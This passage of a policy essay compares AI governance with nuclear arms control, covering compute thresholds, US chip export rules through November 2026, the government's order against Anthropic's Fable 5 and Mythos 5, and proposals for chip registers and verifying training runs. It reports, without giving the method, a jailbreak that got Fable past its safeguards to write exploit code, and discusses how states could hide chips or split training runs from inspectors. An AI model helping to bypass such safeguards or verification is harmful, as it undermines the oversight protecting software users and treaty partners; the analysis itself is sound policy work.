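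Their contrast with uranium is a little too sharp. They write as if nuclear technology depended on rare minerals, but many countries have natural uranium in the ground. The ability to enrich it is scarce, but like the ability to make advanced chips, it is a difficult industrial skill that a determined country can acquire. Pakistan acquired it with stolen designs. Export controls delayed its bomb and those of some other countries but did not prevent them, so the nuclear system also did more to slow the spread of weapons than to stop it.

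A better objection is that the compute needed for a given result keeps falling as algorithms improve. A significant quantity of highly enriched uranium contains 25 kg of uranium-235, and better software cannot reduce that amount. Suppose that inspectors watch every training run above 10²⁶ operations, and that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability halves every year (both figures are illustrative). After three years, a developer could reach the level that once took 10²⁶ operations with about 1.25 × 10²⁵, and the inspectors would not look at that run.

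Daley thinks a limit on training compute is defensible for now, because a very large run still needs a lot of chips and power and leaves evidence before the model is finished. He doubts that training compute will remain a good measure. Developers can now make some models more capable without retraining them, by giving them more computing time to work through each question. A limit on training compute would not capture that improvement.

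Withholding chips can stop a government from training the largest models, but it does much less to stop it from running a copy of somebody else's. Supporters of compute controls recognise this gap, which is the most serious one. Hatz reports that Sastry and colleagues noted that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, and that the release of trained weights has no close nuclear parallel. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) also notes that AI models "spread cheaply once weights are released".

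Oversight of AI may also provoke governments more than oversight of nuclear programmes. Exposing secrets can cancel the benefit of early warning, as in the earlier illustration, and if Vaynman and Volpe are right about integration, inspecting a data centre would expose more secrets than inspecting a reactor. Daley expects a vicious circle in which a government that fears spying restricts what inspectors can see, its rival remains doubtful and demands more access, and the fear of spying grows. Cryptographic methods might help by proving how a chip has been used without revealing anything else, but nobody has shown that they would work against a hostile state.

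The country in the lead has a further reason to refuse if it expects its advantage to last, because warning its rival about each large training run would only help the rival respond. The country behind might see limits on AI as a repeat of the Baruch Plan. But NIPP (2026), an American security think tank, argues that China is behind in chips and foundation models and would gain from slowing everyone else down. It also argues that treating AI as a kind of weapon that governments can count and cap is a category error, because the real contest is over chips, factories and talent.

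The balance in premise 5 is therefore most favourable for the largest training runs, and only while a few companies make the chips they need. Even Horowitz and Kahn agree that export controls can give a country some time before its competitors catch up. They disagree with supporters of compute controls about how much time that is and whether a government should use it to negotiate limits or to extend its lead.

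## AI controls that depend on country or nationality

The United States has withheld its best AI chips from China since October 2022, and in June 2026 it briefly barred almost every foreigner from two American AI models. Some American developers also turn customers away because of who owns them. These measures all treat people or firms differently according to their country, as nuclear overseers do, but each uses a different test.

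### Chip exports from 2022 to early 2026

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the office in the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, began requiring licences to send advanced AI chips to China. The stated reason was military, and a year later the Bureau's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) again tied the rules to China's military modernisation. American officials could not tell whether a chip was being used for military or civilian work, so they restricted sales to everyone in China.

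The 2022 rule covered chips that were fast both at arithmetic and at passing data to other chips. Nvidia responded with versions for China that did arithmetic just as quickly but passed data more slowly. In October 2023 the bureau dropped the data test and relied mainly on a score called total processing performance, which is the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in the figures it works with. Nvidia's H100 does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit figures, so it scores about 15,800, above the main limit of 4,800.

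The bureau also widened the rules to stop resale. The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) explains that by then exporters needed licences to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, and to companies anywhere with a Chinese parent.

In January 2025, in its last days, Joe Biden's administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which divided the whole world into three tiers.

- The United States and 18 allies and partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy chips almost freely.
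- Most other countries faced a cap of 790 million points of processing performance each through 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s (790 million ÷ 15,800). Companies that met American security standards could buy more.
- China, Russia and some twenty other countries, nearly all under American arms embargoes, could get almost none.

The Biden administration sorted countries mainly by alliance, but it did so unevenly. Poland, a NATO member that borders Russia, was in the middle tier along with India and Switzerland. Governments in that tier could double their caps by signing an agreement with Washington on security and export enforcement. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the rule was meant to supply destinations "willing to abide by certain safety and security mitigations", so a country's conduct counted as well as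 its alliances. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most capable unpublished models.

Donald Trump's administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, two days before companies had to comply. It said the rule had "stifled American innovation", as quoted in Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. The decision left Chinese companies still able to obtain American chips through their foreign branches, and the Commerce Department moved to halt those shipments only about a year later, according to The Jakarta Post's *US to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms outside China* (2026).

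Meanwhile, Trump relaxed the rules for China. In December 2025 he said Nvidia could sell the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 per cent of the revenue. The following month the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how officials judge applications to export such chips. The rule excludes military users, requires buyers to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and limits each product's shipments to China and Macau to half of what its maker ships to American customers.

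That limit rises when American companies buy more chips, whatever happens in China, so it protects American supply but has little to do with danger. The payment is even harder to justify on security grounds, because a chip that would help the Chinese army would help it just as much after the US government takes its share. Defenders argue that the sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and slow the growth of Nvidia's Chinese competitors.

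In the Gulf, the United States has set conditions on particular companies. Under American pressure, G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, removed Chinese equipment from its data centres and sold its stakes in Chinese firms. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. The United States was betting that the companies would keep the chips out of Chinese hands. It was not relying on regime type, since both countries are monarchies whose rulers face few checks. Both governments also buy American weapons and have promised large investments in the United States.

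### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

A Chinese developer can train a model over the internet by renting time on chips in a Malaysian data centre. On 19 November 2026 the United States extended its controls to this kind of access, in a rule described in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The rule also formally cancelled the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.

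Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that gives companies with Chinese parents access to more than 12 million points of processing performance in total. The same applies to companies from Macau and countries under American arms embargoes. The threshold equals roughly 330 of Nvidia's newer chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, or about 760 H100s. With 760 H100s, a company would need about 21 times as long to train the largest Llama 3.1 model as Meta did with 16,000. The threshold therefore lets Chinese companies do ordinary computing but not train a model of that size in a reasonable time.

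Exporters must find out who the data centre's customers are and who owns or controls them. If the operator cannot or will not provide this information, the exporter must assume that the restriction applies. Chips already installed can also come under the rule if the operator later starts renting them to a Chinese company, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Systems used only to recommend products or content to customers are exempt.

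The rule also requires licences for most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Department considers diversion unusually likely. American officials doubt that Singapore's government has enough control over its companies to stop a reseller from passing chips on, though few think it wants to use them against the United States. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, a company under American scrutiny, and says some of the chips may have gone to China.

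The rule requires a licence for the United Arab Emirates unless only preapproved companies are involved. It can also restrict close allies. Israeli chip designers, for example, cannot qualify for one of the rule's two approved categories because Israel is not in the groups of countries whose designers are eligible.

| Measure | Whom it restricted | Main test |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 chip rule | Buyers in China | Possible military use |
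| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 (never enforced) | Everyone outside the United States and 18 allies and partners, to different degrees | Alliance, then security commitments |
| H200 rule, January 2026 | Chinese buyers, case by case | Military use and American supply |
| November 2026 rule | Data centres serving Chinese-owned firms; buyers in five more countries and the Emirates | Ownership and risk of resale |

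### China's objections and the American reply

China's foreign ministry called the November rule "typical economic coercion" and "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning the application of US law abroad, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The ministry said Washington had stretched the idea of national security and was holding back China's technology industry without justification. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and said the rule departed from what the two countries' leaders had agreed, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen within days, and the two countries' trade truce was set to expire in January, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*.

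The Commerce Department said it was only bringing remote access into line with the existing controls on chip shipments. According to VOA, the department still says it wants to promote legitimate use of American technology around the world. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, said the rule closed loopholes that China had exploited for years.

China has described the rule's jurisdiction accurately, since the rule affects what a Malaysian company may sell to a Chinese one in Malaysia. The United States can reply that nobody has to buy American chips and that sellers of sensitive goods have long set conditions on their use, as the Nuclear Suppliers Group does. That defence is reasonable, but a country with almost no other supplier of the best chips has little choice but to accept the conditions.

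The criticism that the controls stretch the meaning of national security is also partly fair. The threshold depends on where a customer's parent company is based, so a Chinese drug company renting 800 H100s for research would count towards it just as an arms maker would. American officials answer that the Chinese state can order any Chinese company to help it, and China's 2017 intelligence law does require organisations and citizens to support intelligence work. This worry that China has too much control over its companies is the reverse of the one in the Khan case, where outsiders feared that Pakistan had too little control over its scientists.

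China's complaint about broken understandings is harder to assess, because the two governments have not published everything they agreed. But trade bargaining clearly affects the controls. In November 2025, during the truce, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended for a year a rule that would have extended restrictions to affiliates of blacklisted companies. Those affiliates are unlikely to have become safer just as the trade talks succeeded, so Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that the United States is willing to trade some of its security rules for other things.

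### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of one AI model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards to stop people using it for cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations, which used it to find and repair flaws in their software. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

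The letter ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. It threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). US citizens and permanent residents could keep using the models, but everyone else was barred, including a British bank's security team, a Canadian student in Boston and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The bar on using Fable also applied to British staff at Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped test the model's safeguards before the launch.

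Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). As a result, Americans also lost access under an order aimed at foreigners. Anthropic's other models were unaffected.

The government used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell one company privately that it needs a licence. The government did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg published the text on 16 June. The letter cited a power to put temporary controls on emerging technologies, and a regulation on exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called it unprecedented to use these grounds for a licence requirement that covered every foreign person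 worldwide.

It is also doubtful that using a model counts as exporting it. American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But a Fable user sends a question and receives an answer without seeing the model's weights or code. The Bureau of Industry and Security had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. In January, the House had passed a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that the bureau did not already have that power.

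According to Harvard Law Review, the Commerce Department's best reply is that access to a model may eventually give away some of what its weights contain. A rival can send the model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. The article calls this reply unconvincing, because the same rules do not treat a finished program as released source code merely because a skilled engineer could reconstruct the code from it. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a software company with staff in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

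### Why the government acted

Anthropic said the letter did not explain the danger, but the company understood that it concerned a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Anthropic confirmed that researchers at Amazon had got Fable to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw.

The seriousness of the jailbreak is disputed. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, officials told Fox Business that it had opened up the full hacking abilities of Mythos. Anthropic denied this. In the company's own tests, several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same attack code. If that is right, the order kept foreigners from something they could already get from a Chinese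 developer. But Anthropic had an interest in downplaying the problem, and most of the public detail comes from the company.

The two sides also disagree about how Anthropic behaved. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the jailbreak. An unnamed senior official accused the company of "recklessness" and said its conduct had created a lack of trust. A source close to Anthropic said the company had never refused, and that officials, without giving details, had first demanded that it withdraw Fable within 90 minutes.

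Another explanation is that officials suspected a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Albergotti (2026) reported this in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, relying on one anonymous source, but could not establish which group it was or how it gained access. Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access during their conversations about the order. Even if the report is correct, barring Germans and Canadians was a strange remedy, because Anthropic already refused customers in China and an intruder would have had to get around that ban first.

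In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He would not confirm that a call from Amazon's chief executive had prompted the order. S&P Global (2026) reported that he admitted other departments had not reviewed it, but said the law did not require them to.

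Nationality was a poor test for any of these dangers. An American criminal could have used the jailbreak as easily as a Russian spy, and nearly all the foreigners the order excluded were harmless. The most likely reason officials used nationality is that export law, which applies to foreigners, was one of the few powers they had to stop a company's release at short notice.

In *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, Hoefer (2026) identifies a more lasting question: whether the government should restrict any model with a dangerous ability, or only one that adds to what people can already do elsewhere. Testing for added danger avoids pointless restrictions, but officials would need to know what every rival model can do. Testing for the ability alone is easier, and nobody can recall an ability once it has spread, but this test would cover nearly every leading model. The government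 has not said which test it used.

### The terms for lifting the order

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Officials were by then deciding access more by organisation than by nationality. Americans at unapproved companies still could not use the model, because Anthropic had not yet restored it for anyone outside the approved groups.

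On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government. It also trained a new filter that it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, though the filter also stops more harmless requests. None of these commitments specifically concerned foreigners, which supports the view that nationality had never been the main problem.

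The order changed how other companies behaved. At the administration's request, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model first to partners the government had approved (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). Kessler told Congress that developers now knew his bureau had tools to limit the spread of their models if they did not cooperate voluntarily.

Foreign customers also learned that they could lose a model overnight. In ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models*, a manager at the software security company Black Duck said security leaders around the world were now wary of relying on such services. Iran similarly learned that it could not rely on foreign suppliers when Western governments withheld its reactor fuel after 1979. An ally is much less likely than Iran to respond by building something dangerous,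 but the risk of losing access gives it more reason to develop its own models or use Chinese ones that it can download and keep.

### Developers' own rules on ownership

Anthropic had restricted access by country before the government did. In September 2025 it announced that it would no longer serve companies more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in places where it does not offer its products, such as China. The ban applies wherever the customer operates, so it covers a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore. It does not depend on the nationality of individual users, so a Chinese citizen who works for a French company in Paris can use Claude.

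Anthropic's reasons were close to the American government's. It said that Chinese law could force such firms to share data or help the intelligence services, whatever their managers wanted. It also feared that they would pass AI abilities to the Chinese armed forces or use distillation to build competing models. An executive told the Financial Times that the policy would cost Anthropic low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. Anthropic probably believes at least some of what it says about the danger, since it is giving up that much money, but it also gains if competitors find its models harder to copy.

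A majority-ownership test is easy to apply but easy to avoid. A Chinese investor with 49 per cent of a company may have more influence over it than dozens of small shareholders who hold the rest. Customers can also rent access through a middleman, as they can with chips. OpenAI does not offer its services in China, and in 2024 it began blocking developers connecting from there.

### Chips in return for safety commitments

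Governments could also use access to chips as a reward. In the 2024 article "Chips for Peace", the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe proposed that the United States and its allies form a group whose members would commit to regulating their own frontier AI developers, sharing the benefits of safe AI widely, and using export controls to prevent countries outside the group from undercutting the rules.

Under this plan, a country would qualify mainly by what it agreed to do. The advantage over a list of allies is that a distrusted government could improve its position by changing its conduct. In Kydd's terms, the agreement would need less trust because members would gain more from mutual restraint and could lose their chip supply if they cheated.

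O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" takes its name from Atoms for Peace, the programme under which the United States helped other countries with civil nuclear work from the 1950s. That programme supplied the Tehran reactor, which Iran's present rulers inherited from the Shah. AI chips carry less of this risk because newer ones overtake them within a few years. If a supplier lost trust in a government, it could stop deliveries and the government's advantage would fade, though the country would keep any model weights or expertise it had already gained.

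Under the proposal, members would still have to judge which governments to trust. They would decide whether a country was keeping its safety commitments, and the countries that make the chips would have the most influence. The IAEA's experience with South Korea and Iran suggests that members might be more lenient with their allies. China, which is building its own chip industry, might also prefer to stay outside a group that the United States had founded.

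### Smuggling, substitutes and the Chinese lag

Export controls have not kept all restricted chips out of China. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with a middle estimate of about 140,000. In December 2025, American prosecutors said a single network had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips.

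Chinese developers have also bought chips legally. DeepSeek said it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia had designed to stay within the 2022 limits. Even so, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. He had no obvious reason to make American policy look effective, so this is fairly good evidence that the controls were causing difficulties.

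Those difficulties also give Chinese companies a reason to buy from Chinese chipmakers, chiefly Huawei. Kessler estimated in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, far fewer than Nvidia. In 2025 China's government discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market, and Reuters reported that it had told state-funded data centres to use only domestic chips. China had set a goal of self-sufficiency years before October 2022 and might have pursued it anyway, but the controls gave its chipmakers customers who might otherwise have bought from Nvidia.

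Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated at the start of 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from about four to fourteen months. In late 2025, it had estimated that the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were about three months behind the leading models. The estimates differ partly because the open-weight group includes American models such as Meta's. Both are now about a year old and rely on test scores, which developers can raise by training for the tests.

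Chinese developers already lagged before there were any controls, though supporters of the controls sometimes cite the lag as evidence that they work. OpenAI announced GPT-3 in 2020, more than two years before the first chip rule, and Chinese laboratories took about a year or more to match it. American companies also had more money to spend and had hired many of the leading researchers, some of them Chinese. But Chinese developers have learned from published American research and, according to Anthropic, from distilling its models, which would shorten the lag even if the controls were working well.

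The length of the lag is also a poor guide to how short of chips the follower is. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that better software halves the compute needed for a given ability every year. A company whose compute never grew would be seven months late if it had about two-thirds of what the leader had used (0.5 raised to the power 7/12). If its compute doubled every year, it could start with about 45 per cent and also be seven months late (0.25 raised to the power 7/12). Differences in skill or data would widen the range of possible shortfalls further.

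Nobody can observe how far behind China would be without the controls, so an analyst cannot say how many months of the gap they account for. The controls may have prevented Chinese developers from catching up, or they may have made little difference to the developers' best models while limiting how many customers they can serve. A company short of chips might use nearly all of them to train one excellent model and have few left to run it. The model's test scores would be close to the leader's, but far fewer people could use it.

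## Agreements on AI between governments that do not trust each other

Export controls slow a rival without requiring any promises from it, but an agreement on AI would depend on promises, so the United States and China would each need reason to believe the other was keeping them. Governments faced the same problem with the atomic bomb in 1946, and some of the Americans who knew most about the bomb concluded that inspection alone could not solve it.

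### The plans of 1946

In early 1946 Dean Acheson, the American under-secretary of state, led a committee on how the world might control atomic energy. Its five consultants included David Lilienthal, who ran a federal electricity agency, and Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. They published their proposals in March as the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

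The consultants rejected a plan to let each country run its own nuclear plants and have inspectors check them. Peaceful and military work used the same plants, so inspectors would have to catch small diversions or guess at motives. A plant's engineers would know it better than any inspector, and few good scientists would want a career of looking for other people's misdeeds. The consultants also expected countries with their own plants to compete for a better position in case the agreement collapsed, and they thought "police-like methods" could not withstand the resulting suspicion.

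The 1946 Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority should own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. Countries could still do safer work, such as medical research, under licence. If anyone else built an enrichment plant for any purpose, that would be a breach, so nobody would have to judge the builder's intentions. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries. A government that seized the plants on its soil would gain little, because its rivals could seize the ones on theirs.

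President Harry Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations, which he did in June 1946 with changes of his own. Baruch wanted swift punishment for violators and wanted the permanent members of the Security Council to give up their veto over it. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries first ban atomic bombs and destroy existing ones, then discuss controls.

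Each government asked the other to take the larger risk first. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and give up its uranium when only America had bombs, while Gromyko's would have required the United States to disarm with no way to check what Soviet scientists were doing. At the end of December the UN's atomic energy commission backed the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not pass the Security Council without Soviet consent. Joseph Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and many historians doubt that he would have accepted any version of the plan.

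Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe studied the Baruch Plan for its relevance to AI in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021). They found that radical plans can win broad support, even from hard-headed officials, when people face a technology that might destroy them, but that this support can be shallow or cynical. Some of Baruch's backers expected the Soviet Union to refuse and wanted credit for making the offer. Zaidi and Dafoe also think secrecy may have done harm, because it left the public and many politicians badly informed. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need twenty years to build its own bomb, but it took four.

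An international authority with the sole right to train the most powerful AI models would have the same appeal as the one Lilienthal proposed for nuclear work, because any other large training run would be a breach, whatever its purpose. But almost nobody had a nuclear industry to hand over in 1946, whereas today's AI developers are private companies with shareholders. Governments would have to take the work away from these companies before they could share it.

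### How Argentina and Brazil came to inspect each other

The rivals Argentina and Brazil later built a system of mutual inspection without first joining the NPT. In the 1970s and early 1980s, military governments ruled both countries, and both were secretly learning to enrich uranium. Argentina announced in November 1983 that it had succeeded, a few weeks before an elected president, Raúl Alfonsín, took office. Brazil's armed forces were running a programme outside international inspection, and the air force had dug a deep shaft in the Amazon region that looked suited to a nuclear test.

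Argentina and Brazil began with steps that were easy to take but could have embarrassed them. In 1985 Argentina's president, Raúl Alfonsín, and Brazil's new civilian president, José Sarney, set up a joint group on nuclear policy. In 1987 Alfonsín took Sarney to see the once-secret enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu. That September, before telling the public, Sarney told Alfonsín that Brazil could also enrich uranium. The following year he invited Alfonsín to the Brazilian navy's centrifuge site. In 1990 Sarney's successor, Fernando Collor, publicly closed Brazil's nuclear test shaft at Cachimbo.

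Formal inspection came only after these visits. In 1991 Argentina and Brazil promised to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes and set up a joint agency, ABACC, to check that they did. Inspectors from each country examine the other's plants. The IAEA joined by a separate agreement at the end of that year, so each country can also rely on an outside body's checks. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

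Each step fit the pattern Kydd describes, because it was large enough to be informative and small enough that either country could withstand a disappointment. But Argentina and Brazil had advantages that the United States and China lack. They had not fought each other since 1852, they had settled their main dispute, over dams on the Paraná river, in 1979, and neither had a bomb to give up. Both new civilian governments also wanted more control over their armed forces, and opening military laboratories to foreigners helped them gain it.

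In 2004 Brazil put panels around the centrifuges at its Resende plant to hide them from IAEA inspectors, saying it was protecting its technology. After months of argument, Brazil and the agency agreed that inspectors could examine the pipes and valves but not the centrifuges. Inspectors could measure the uranium going in and coming out, which was enough to tell how far Brazil had enriched it.

### Why arms control is rare

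The Resende compromise worked because inspectors could verify compliance without seeing the technology Brazil wanted to keep secret. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this is often impossible. An agreement needs enough inspection to catch cheating, but inspection may also reveal information that makes the inspected side easier to attack or outcompete. If catching cheating requires more access than a government can safely allow, the two sides cannot reach an agreement, even if both would prefer mutual restraint to an arms race.

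In Iraq in the 1990s, for example, UN inspectors needed to visit security headquarters and presidential sites because Iraqi officials had hidden weapons documents in such places. These were also the places where Saddam Hussein's guards protected him from coups and air strikes. American officials acknowledged in 1999 that their intelligence services had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi security forces. So Saddam had a reason to obstruct inspectors whether or not he still had weapons.

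The further inspectors go into a data centre, the more they learn about compliance, but they also learn more secrets.

| Access | What inspectors could learn about compliance | What the owner would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and electricity records | That a large site exists and roughly how many chips it could power | Its location and size, which rivals probably know already |
| A visit to count chips and trace cables | Whether the declaration is accurate and the chips are wired for large training runs | Layout, suppliers and weak points in the power and cooling |
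| Summaries of the traffic between chips | Whether the chips are probably training a model or serving customers | How busy the site is, and some hints about the model's design |
| Code, training data and weights | What the developer trained, and on what | Nearly everything that gives the developer its lead |

Counting chips may be enough to verify a limit on how many a country owns. Verifying a ban on training models for cyberattacks would need the kind of access near the bottom of the table, which few governments would give a rival. What governments promise therefore matters as much as who inspects them, and much recent technical work is on ways to answer one narrow question about a data centre without revealing anything else about it.

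### Counting chips

Many of the proposals begin with a register of advanced chips. Chipmakers would report each chip's serial number and buyer, and owners would report resales and scrapped chips. Inspectors would then visit a random sample of sites to check whether the chips were there. The 2015 Iran deal used the same idea when it put centrifuge workshops under continuous monitoring.

Inventories of nuclear material never balance exactly, and a register of AI chips would have a similar problem. If the world had 10 million chips as fast as Nvidia's H100 and the register were 99 per cent accurate, 100,000 chips would be in doubt. Running at 40 per cent of their top speed, a typical rate for large training runs, 100,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in about a month. A 1 per cent error could therefore hide a larger training run than Meta's for Llama 3.1, but only if the missing chips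 had one owner and were in one place or a few.

Timing messages to chips can help with the count by limiting where each chip could be. A signal travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond. If a trusted server in Kuala Lumpur sends a chip a message and gets a signed reply within 2 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 200 kilometres away. A reply from Shenzhen, some 2,500 kilometres away, would take at least 25 milliseconds. An owner can make a chip seem further away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it seem closer. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had developed optional software that could let customers track their chips, partly by timing messages in this way.

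A register would detect large diversions from known factories, and location checks would catch many resold chips. Neither would find chips smuggled before the register began, and a chip that did not respond to a location check might be broken or might be in China. Chips that China makes itself would go uncounted unless foreign inspectors could enter Chinese factories, and China would need similar access to count chips made in America. The Chinese government also has doubts about monitored hardware. In July 2025 its regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether the company's H20 chips contained a back door, which Nvidia denied.

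*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes one of the strictest systems of this kind. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limited the scale of AI training, tracked chips and checked how their owners used them. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a fortieth of what the largest Llama 3.1 model used. It would also require any cluster more powerful than sixteen H100 chips to be in a declared, monitored site. It would exempt smaller clusters from this rule because sixteen H100s running at 40 per cent of top speed would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations.

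The treaty would also ban research towards superintelligence, which raises the objection of 1946. Research is harder to monitor than chips, which stay where their owners put them, because checking a ban would mean keeping track of what thousands of scientists are thinking about and telling one another. According to the proposal, the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but progress in AI or in methods of developing it would make the treaty less effective, so an agreement would become harder to verify with each year of delay.

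### Inspecting data centres

Inspectors can look inside the data centres a country declares, but someone has to find the undeclared ones first. An H100 uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, so 100,000 of them need about 140 megawatts, as much as a small city. Satellites can see the cooling equipment and power lines at such a site. A site with 10,000 chips would need only 14 megawatts, which is ordinary for a factory, and could reach 10²⁶ operations in about ten months. Satellite inspection therefore works better against a country that breaks an agreement quickly with many chips than against one that uses fewer chips over a longer period.

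Developers can also spread one training run over several sites, so inspectors cannot assume that a run happens in one place. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion adjustable numbers on chips in five countries, connected over the internet. The run was far smaller than a frontier run, using about 6 × 10²² operations, well under 1 per cent of what Meta had used for Llama.

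The wiring inside a declared site can help an inspector tell whether its chips are set up to train a large model. Chips that train a large model together have to exchange huge amounts of data constantly, while chips that answer customers' questions can work in small groups. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the research organisation RAND proposed in 2024 that chipmakers could build chips in fixed groups, with fast connections inside the group and slow ones to the outside. A buyer could run models on these chips, but training a large one would be very slow. An inspector would only need to check that nobody had tampered with the connections.

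This method would detect a large conventional training run in a building meant for customers, but it would miss a developer who improved a model with work that needs little communication between chips. For example, when developers reinforce a model's successful attempts at programming, much of the computing goes into producing the attempts, and separate groups of chips can do that work. As developers do more of this kind of training, wiring becomes a weaker guide to what a data centre is for.

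### Confirming what a training run did

Yonadav Shavit's paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), whose title refers to a language model from Google's DeepMind, proposes a way to check a training run after the fact. The developer records the training data in order, the settings, and copies of the weights at intervals. Each chip occasionally stores a short fingerprint of the numbers in its memory, which would change if the numbers were altered. Inspectors take a random sample of chips and check whether their fingerprints match the record. They also repeat short stretches of the training on computers that both sides trust, to check whether the recorded data and settings produce the recorded weights.

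Sampling makes this practical. If a developer uses 5 per cent of its chips for a secret run, a sample of 60 chips will include at least one of them about 95 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). If the secret run uses only 1 per cent, the chance falls to about 45 per cent, and inspectors would need to sample around 300 chips for a 95 per cent chance. The sample sizes needed do not depend on the size of the data centre, as long as inspectors can choose from every chip in it.

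Inspectors could use the method to catch a developer that understated the size of a run or trained on forbidden data. It would not work for chips the inspectors did not know about, so it depends on an accurate register. Repeated calculations also never match perfectly, because chips round their results slightly differently, so inspectors have to allow a margin of error in which a careful cheat might hide something. The record also would not show what the owner meant to do with the model afterwards.

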